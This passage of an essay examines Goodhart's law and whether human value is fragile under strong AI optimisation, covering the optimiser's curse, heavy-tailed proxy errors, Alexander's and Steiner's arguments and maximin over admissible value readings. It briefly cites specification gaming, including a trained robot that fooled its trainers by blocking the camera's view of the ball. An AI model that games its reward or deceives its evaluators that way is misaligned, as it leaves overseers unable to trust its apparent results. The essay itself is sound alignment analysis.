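The optimiser's curse is that the option with the highest estimated value is usually worse than its estimate, even if the estimates are right on average. Suppose one holiday is worth 6 to the woman and another is worth 4, and each estimate is independently 3 too high or 3 too low with equal probability, giving four equally likely cases.

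| Estimate of first holiday | Estimate of second holiday | Choice | Estimated value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7 | First | 9 | 6 |
| 9 | 1 | First | 9 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | Second | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | First | 3 | 6 |

On average she expects 7 and gets 5.5, so she is disappointed. But if she chose at random, she would average only 5. A commenter on the essay likewise objects that, under fairly weak assumptions about the errors, people who optimise still do better on average than people who don't. Another commenter points out that the curse also applies to buying apples in a grocery store, and asks why it should lead to catastrophe in a carefully designed machine.

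Worley answers that a superintelligent machine will optimise so hard that any deviation will become large enough to matter. He says milder optimisation would help only if it put a finite limit on the deviation. But if the proxy's error is at most $e$ on every feasible outcome, the $2e$ bound limits the deviation even under the strongest optimisation. So Worley's argument holds only if the proxy's error is large on some outcome the machine can reach.

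El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that Goodhart's law depends critically on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal. Optimising the measure is more likely to work against the goal if very large gaps are not too rare.

An example shows why the typical size of the gap isn't enough. Suppose the true values of outcomes follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a measured score is the true value plus an independent error. The errors also have a standard deviation of 1, but they can follow a bell curve, a distribution with exponential tails, or one with power-law tails (with density proportional to $1/(1+x^2)^2$). The table gives the expected true value of an outcome with a given measured score.

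| Measured score | Bell-curve errors | Exponential tails | Power-law tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 1.4 | 0.04 |

At a score of 3, a designer would hardly notice whether the errors followed a bell curve or the power law. At a score of 100, the outcome is excellent with bell-curve errors but only about as good as a random outcome with power-law errors, because a huge score then almost always comes from a huge error. Worley would need to show that errors in inferred values have tails like the power law's, while Shah would need some evidence that they don't, or that people would stop the machine before it reached such scores.

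### Ordinary agreement and extreme disagreement

Alexander (2018) connects the two claims more strongly in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*. The essay begins with the statistical observation that people with strong arms usually have strong grips, but the person with the strongest arm rarely has the strongest grip.

Scott Alexander thinks that words such as "happiness" bundle together many correlated things in the same way. Scandinavian countries rank highest when surveys ask people to rate their lives, Latin American countries when they ask about positive emotion, and African countries when they ask about meaning. A child learns the word from clear cases, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in constant pain. These cases don't settle whether happiness is mostly rating one's own life highly or mostly feeling positive emotion. Two people could therefore learn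 slightly different concepts and agree that Costa Rica is happier than North Korea, but disagree about whether it is happier than Finland. Alexander suggests that they might agree on 99.9% of questions and never notice the difference.

He then applies this to morality. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow moral rules all approve of giving to charity and condemn stealing from the poor. But he says that, taken to extremes, utilitarianism would fill the universe with rats on heroin, while religious morality would have everyone singing praise inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. He compares the theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a track as far as West Oakland and then run to opposite ends of the map.

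With invented scores, the argument looks like this.

| Outcome | Utilitarian reading | Religious reading |
|---|---|---|
| Steal from the poor | −5 | −5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Give to charity | 5 | 5 |
| Rats on heroin everywhere | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| Praise inside giant cubes | −1,000 | 1,000 |

If only the first three outcomes are feasible, a machine that optimises either reading gives to charity, and nobody loses anything. If all five are feasible, a machine that optimises one reading chooses the worst outcome by the other. A designer who tested the readings only on familiar cases would find no difference between them.

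The same pair of readings can therefore support both claims. They fit the same ordinary judgements but attribute very different preferences, which is interpretive instability. If one of them is right, the other is a proxy that works in every familiar case but has disastrous results under strong optimisation. The pair meets the hardest of the premises connecting the claims, that the two readings be close, but only if we measure closeness on ordinary cases. Once all five outcomes are feasible, the two columns are almost exact opposites by the distance that Skalse and colleagues designed to track loss.

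The argument also assumes that the optimising machine can reach the extreme outcomes, and that it will follow one theory all the way instead of stopping when the results are good enough. Alexander recognises that the machine's power matters when he says that utilitarianism works fine as long as creating and destroying people is hard.

Alexander's opening observation can't show that the extremes are terrible. Suppose that arm and grip strength follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.8 in a population of a million. The person with the strongest arm would be about 4.9 standard deviations above average in arm strength, and we should expect their grip strength to be about 3.9 above average. That is still among the strongest 1 in 20,000, so choosing by arm strength sacrifices little grip strength. Alexander notices this problem and turns to the train map because of it, writing that from a religious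 point of view the universe of euphoric nervous tissue isn't second best but "completely abominable". However, the map illustrates the divergence without giving evidence for it. The evidence is our reaction to his examples, as it is with Yudkowsky's.

*Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* disputes the happiness example, arguing that the most meaningful life is a constant struggle for an important goal, so people have to give up positive emotion to gain meaning at every level, not only at the extremes. If so, two people with different concepts of happiness would disagree about ordinary lives and would soon notice. This would weaken the happiness example but not the moral one, since nearly everyone agrees about stealing from the poor.

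Disagreement at the extremes does not have to lead to disaster either. One commenter on Alexander's essay suggests collecting all the plausible value functions, scaling them so that they roughly agree on ordinary cases, and choosing the option with the best worst-case score. Given the options in the table, a machine that did this would give to charity, which scores 5 on both readings, even though it could reach the extremes. The method depends on including every reading that matters, because if the designer left out the religious one, the machine would choose the rats.

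### From disaster to having no settled values

Alexander comes close to making the opposite inference, from horrifying extremes to the absence of settled values, which some readers of his essay discuss. He says his intuitions tell him to follow several train lines at once, so the destinations seem repugnant to him after the lines separate. He concludes that finding a morality for such extremes may be impossible, because "any moral rule followed to infinity" will diverge from much of what we mean by morality. He adds that this is a problem only for people like him, who think ethics depends on our conception of it, because someone who believes in moral facts independent of that conception can try to do what is right.

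One commenter thought that if Alexander had no real moral system, he should be indifferent between the two extremes, and asked why he would be disgusted by both. Another commenter, gjm, replied that disgust could be an immediate reaction that a person might reject on reflection. For example, someone might feel worse about killing cute animals than ugly ones but decide that cuteness shouldn't count. She could also react strongly to both extremes without reaching a considered judgement about them.

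gjm's reply shows that disgust doesn't prove that someone has a settled system. But the disasters don't prove that she lacks one either. If she consistently rejects both the rats and the cubes, the obvious explanation is that each theory leaves out something she cares about, just as a menu of plain rice leaves out a decent dinner. The failure of two simple rules is evidence against those rules.

Asking her to compare cases would give better evidence of unsettled values. She might rank the rats above the cubes on Monday and below them on Friday, or change her answer when the questioner reversed the order. If she kept doing so after careful thought, an interpreter would have some reason to doubt that she had a settled preference between them, though she could still be quite certain that she wanted neither.

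## Whether value can be fragile without a single correct interpretation

Calling value fragile means comparing an outcome with a standard. Someone who thinks human preferences are indeterminate might therefore conclude that value can't be fragile, because there is nothing definite to lose.

Steiner comes close to this view in *Reducing Goodhart*, a sequence of five essays. He set out to describe machines that would escape Goodhart's law and came to think that the usual way of stating the law had led him to talk nonsense.

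### Steiner's case against true values

The usual statement of fragility compares a proxy with a person's true values. Steiner denies that people have true values in this sense. The cake buyer is a physical system with no value function written inside her. Anyone who attributes values to her has to decide where that system begins and ends, which environment to consider her in, how to infer what she wants from what she does, how to resolve conflicts in the results, and how to extend them to new situations. Steiner thinks that no way of making these choices is privileged, and that different choices can give very different values.

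When someone says she likes dancing, we think of her day as a series of activities, such as a bus ride or an evening out. When she says she likes the taste of sugar, we think of momentary sensations. Both descriptions are useful, and neither is the true one. But a machine that combined them badly might keep her at home eating sugar forever, which nobody would accept as what she wanted.

One commenter prefers to say that a person has many preferences, which sometimes conflict. Someone who could divert a runaway tram towards one person to save five wants both to save lives and not to kill. On this view, the conflict is a fact about her, not a product of how we describe her. Steiner accepts this way of talking for many cases, but he expects thousands of overlapping models of a person, most of which are more like rival descriptions of a thermostat than like parties who could bargain with each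 other.

Steiner calls the usual picture Absolute Goodhart. It makes a person's true values a tiny target, and a near miss is ruinous. Since any machine that learns values is only a complicated proxy, the project looks hopeless. In the picture he calls Relative Goodhart, we compare one reasonable model of a person with other reasonable models of her, and optimisation causes trouble by driving the models apart. He considers this progress, because a designer can't compare a model with true values that he doesn't know, but he can compare it with other models. (In practice, he would need to translate between models that describe the world in different terms, which Steiner lists as an unsolved problem.)

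The last essay, *Goodhart: Endgame*, concludes that a machine only has to land "somewhere in the fuzzy blob of values that can be imputed to us". Steiner also wants the machine to learn how people want it to model them, and to be cautious about creating situations where reasonable models disagree, so an outcome isn't acceptable just because some imputed values favour it. He thinks the notion of human preferences breaks down in those situations, and doesn't think they conceal a wonderful future that nobody can yet describe.

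Disagreement between models is not enough to support that last claim. Two models might disagree about a strange future because one is right and the other is wrong, so the future could be as wonderful as the correct model predicts.

### Is the difficulty only one of finding out?

Another commenter makes a similar point about the whole argument. Steiner's list describes choices someone faces when trying to discover a person's values. It shows that discovering them is difficult, but a good description of the person's values could exist even if nobody could find it.

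Suppose an engineer writes a value function into a robot's code. Observers could still describe the robot as a circuit, a program or a set of control loops, and they might attribute different goals to it under each description. But "the function the engineer wrote" refers to exactly one thing. So having many descriptions doesn't show that a system lacks definite values.

But the example doesn't show that people resemble the robot, because nobody can point to something in the cake buyer the way the engineer can point to a line of code. Steiner also needs the premise that no fact about the buyer, including facts about her brain, favours one description. Quine and Dennett would probably find that plausible, and Lewis would resist it. The list of choices is compatible with either view, so by itself it shows at most that we don't know which description is correct.

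Whether someone's values have a single correct interpretation affects what a designer should do. Steiner imagines ten models of someone's taste in food. A strange meal scores 2 out of 10 on nine of them and 1,000 out of 10 on the tenth. Suppose an ordinary dinner scores 8 on all ten. If one of the models is true and each is equally likely, the strange meal has an expected value of 101.8, and the designer should serve it, provided that he trusts the figure of 1,000. Steiner accepts that averaging would be correct if the uncertainty were about a hidden fact. If there is no such fact, there is no 10% chance that the tenth model is true, and the designer can give more weight to the low scores and serve the ordinary dinner.

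The commenter who thought the list showed only difficulty also argues that Goodhart's law is an impossibility result. Such results are stronger when they assume more in the designer's favour. Goodhart arguments assume that true values exist and show that proxies fail even then, so the designer can't be better off if true values don't exist.

Under ignorance this is right, because a designer who doesn't know the standard is no better off than one who does. Under indeterminacy it depends on what counts as success. Suppose that on each of three readings, 1% of outcomes are good, and no outcome is good on more than one reading. If the machine succeeds whenever its outcome is good on at least one reading, the target grows from 1% of outcomes to 3%. If the outcome has to be good on all three, the machine can't succeed. The commenter also overstates what the Goodhart arguments prove, since the $2e$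 bound guarantees that some proxies succeed.

A different objector argues that without a fact about what someone wants overall, there would be no fact about whether a machine is aligned with her, and so no alignment problem. The objector adds that results like Armstrong and Mindermann's concern what an observer can learn from behaviour alone, not whether values exist, and that we know other things about people, such as that they evolved.

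The objector is right about the theorem. Steiner replies that we can infer what a person wants from evolution only if we already know what evolved creatures tend to want, which we could learn only by interpreting some of them. He uses his own driving as an example. He may want to survive but have a poor feel for statistics, or he may want something more complicated than survival and drive quite sensibly. Natural selection could have produced either kind of person.

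But the argument about alignment fails even if there is no fact about what someone wants overall. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, yet a man with no hair is bald. Similarly, even if there is no fact about whether the woman wants cake or wants to give it up, a machine that gives her plain boiled rice every evening is misaligned with her, because it serves her badly either way.

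### Loss on every admissible reading

In a theory of vagueness that Kit Fine developed in 1975, a vague statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. We can apply the same idea to loss and say that value is determinately lost when an outcome is poor on every acceptable interpretation of human values.

For an outcome $x$, let the share of value lost on reading $I$ be

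$$\ell_I(x) = \frac{\max V_I - V_I(x)}{\max V_I - \min V_I},$$

where the maximum and minimum are over feasible outcomes. The determinate loss is the smallest of these shares across all admissible readings. If it is 0.9, then at least 90% of the attainable value is gone whichever reading we use.

Fragility then becomes the claim that some proxy close to an admissible reading selects an outcome with a determinate loss near 1. The proxy only needs to be close to one admissible reading, because no proxy can be within $\delta$ of two readings more than $2\delta$ apart. When interpretation is very unstable, a proxy that is nearly right on one reading is badly wrong on another.

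Many everyday examples of Goodhart's law are determinate losses. *Goodhart: Endgame* mentions dolphins that earn a reward for each piece of litter they bring and learn to tear the litter into smaller pieces. In another example, a robot being trained to pick up a ball fooled its trainers by putting its hand between the ball and the camera. Torn litter doesn't help with a clean pool, healthy dolphins or happy visitors, whichever of these the dolphins' trainers care about most. Steiner agrees that such cases cause no trouble for someone who talks about true values, since people were simply wrong about what the training would produce.

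Some disasters are not determinate losses. A machine that perfectly optimises an admissible reading never causes a determinate loss, because its outcome is the best possible on that reading. If the utilitarian reading in Alexander's essay is admissible, a universe of rats on heroin is not a determinate loss, however horrible it is on the religious reading. The trouble that Steiner calls Relative Goodhart is therefore mostly interpretive instability made more harmful by optimisation, rather than fragility.

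Instability also limits determinate loss, which is loss on every admissible reading. For a given outcome, each additional reading can reduce the determinate loss but never increase it. If every reward function in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem were admissible, nothing would be determinately lost, because any outcome is best on some of them. Someone who thinks that value is fragile without a single correct interpretation must therefore hold that the admissible readings are fairly limited.

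### Choosing the option with the best worst score

A designer who can't narrow the readings to one still has to choose a menu. Suppose three readings of the cake buyer are admissible.

| Weekly menu | She likes cake | She wants to give cake up | She wants an evening treat | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake every evening | 10 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Cake on two evenings, fruit on five | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
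| Plain rice every evening | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Rice is the worst menu on all three readings, so serving it would be a total determinate loss. The readings disagree about the other two menus. Maximin, the rule a commenter proposed for Alexander's two moralities, picks the menu whose lowest score is highest. Here that is cake on two evenings, which scores at least 5 on every reading.

The rule can sacrifice a lot of value. Compared with cake every evening, the mixed menu scores 5 points lower if she likes cake and 3 lower if she wants a treat, but 4 higher if she wants to give cake up. If one of the readings is true and each is equally likely, cake every evening is the better choice, averaging 6.7 points against 5.3. Maximin ignores the probabilities, so the designer would serve the mixed menu even if he were 98% sure that she simply likes cake.

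Maximin also compares scores from different readings, and there may be no justification for doing so. Adding 10 to every score in the column where she wants to give cake up leaves her preferences on that reading unchanged, including her preferences between gambles. *All I know is Goodhart*, an essay on how to use the knowledge that a proxy is imperfect, groups together functions that differ only by an added constant. But after the addition, the options' lowest scores are 8, 5 and 0, so the machine serves cake every evening.

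The designer could prevent this by rescaling the scores on each reading so that the worst feasible menu gets 0 and the best gets 1. The lowest scores are then 0.2 for cake every evening, 0.5 for the mixed menu and 0 for rice, so the machine chooses the mixed menu again. But adding a menu that the machine would never serve can now change its choice. Suppose the catalogue adds cake at every meal, which before rescaling scores −94 if she wants to give cake up and 0 on the other two readings. On the reading where she wants to give cake up, this stretches the scale so much that cake every evening rises from 0.2 to 0.96. The mixed menu's lowest score is still 0.5, so the machine switches to cake every evening.

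The rule can also fail if the designer includes an eccentric reading. Suppose that on one reading she has taken a vow of austerity, so rice scores 10 and everything else scores 0. All three original menus then have a lowest score of 0, so they tie under the rule. Omitting a reading can be just as bad, as it was with those moralities. So a designer who uses maximin still has to decide which readings are sensible.

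A commenter on *Goodhart: Endgame* objects that any cautious rule of this kind runs into difficulty when every option is unfamiliar. This can happen because the future differs from the past, especially if we want machines to invent new technologies. Steiner wouldn't trust his own judgement about situations that someone had selected because he judged them strangely, and the commenter agreed. But a new disease, for example, can make doing nothing as unfamiliar as any treatment. If reasonable models disagree badly about every option, even the best worst-case score may be terrible.

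### How much has to be settled

Some claims about loss depend on fewer facts than others. Neth proves how much the true value function can change before each of his conditions for proxy failure stops holding.

Compactness still holds if we multiply every value by the same positive number and add a constant. Other changes can break it even if they keep outcomes in the same order, as the S-shaped function did in the example of happiness and beauty. Compactness therefore requires there to be facts about the relative sizes of differences in value. Actual Balance still holds under any change that keeps outcomes in the same order, because it only compares the starting state with states in which an omitted attribute is at its floor. Minimal Balance depends only on which feasible states are best, so it still holds under any change that leaves those the same, even if the change reorders all the others.

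Neth concludes that we can accept the two Balance conditions without believing in a unique value function. Minimal Balance doesn't even require a ranking of all the states, as long as some of them are best.

Fragility needs more than this, because it is a claim about the size of the loss. Suppose three outcomes are worth 10, 6 and 0, and the machine chooses the middle one. It loses 40% of the attainable value. If the only facts are about the order of the outcomes, we could equally score them 10, 9.9 and 0, and then it loses 1%. Neth also defines measures of how much value is lost by using a proxy, and these again assume facts about relative differences. A machine that picks the worst feasible outcome is an exception, because it loses 100% under any scores that keep the order.

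Neth's theorems compare different ways of assigning numbers to one set of values. They don't cover readings that differ on which outcomes are best, as the three readings of the cake buyer do. A condition that holds on one such reading may fail on another, so we have to check each reading separately.

The check can succeed even when the disagreement is severe. Suppose people can divide nine units of resources among happiness, beauty and freedom, and currently give three to each. On one reading, the value of a state is happiness multiplied by beauty, and on another it is happiness multiplied by freedom. The proxy counts only happiness.

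| Happiness, beauty, freedom | Value on the beauty reading | Value on the freedom reading |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3 (the present) | 9 | 9 |
| 4.5, 4.5, 0 | 20.25 | 0 |
| 4.5, 0, 4.5 | 0 | 20.25 |
| 9, 0, 0 (the proxy's choice) | 0 | 0 |

The best state on each reading is worthless on the other. Yet a machine that maximises happiness alone, as a proxy for value, destroys all value on both readings because it drives every other attribute to its lowest level. Actual Balance holds on both readings, with beauty as the crucial attribute on one and freedom on the other. Two people could therefore agree that the machine had made the world worse than it is today, even if they could never agree on an ideal future.

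We have to apply Actual Balance to each reading first and combine the results afterwards. Neth remarks that the order in Actual Balance need not be complete, so we could instead apply the condition once, to a shared order in which one state is better than another only if it is better on both readings. Actual Balance fails for that order here. The state without beauty is worth 20.25 on the freedom reading, so the present is not better than every state without beauty in the shared order. By the same reasoning, it is not better than every state without freedom.

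### Contradictory and under-defined values

Each of these readings is consistent, so each has a best outcome. Carlsmith considers defining fragility for any value system, whether or not anyone has reflected on it. He notes that it may be unclear what it means to optimise a value system very hard, or at all, if the system contains an active contradiction.

If we take Maurice's cyclic preferences among three holidays at face value, then whichever holiday a machine books for him, he prefers one of the others. No holiday is best, so we can't measure how far the machine fell short of the best. But if he prefers all three holidays to a week in hospital, a machine that put him in hospital would have served him worse than it could have. We could say that he lost something, but not what share of the attainable value.

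One response to unsettled values is to choose a standard. A commenter on Steiner's sequence proposes adopting whatever people would want after ideal reflection, even if they want something different now. Steiner replies that this idea is too loosely described to count as a value function.

Steiner credits Armstrong with much of his own position, including the ideas that human preferences are under-defined, that this accounts for part of what people call Goodhart's law, and that designers can simply pick something that seems good. The two differ about what to build. As one commenter understands him, Armstrong thinks the end result has to be a utility function, because an agent that maximises one is stable when it reflects on its own values. Steiner doesn't require this and is more interested in new methods for learning the whole structure of our models of people.

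If designers pick a utility function, they supply the missing standard, and losses by that standard become definite. Suppose their function ranks the mixed menu highest for the cake buyer. A machine that sends her cake every evening then makes an error by that standard, but someone who thinks she simply likes cake can reply that the machine sent the best menu available. That reply isn't possible for the rice, which is not the best menu on any of the three readings.
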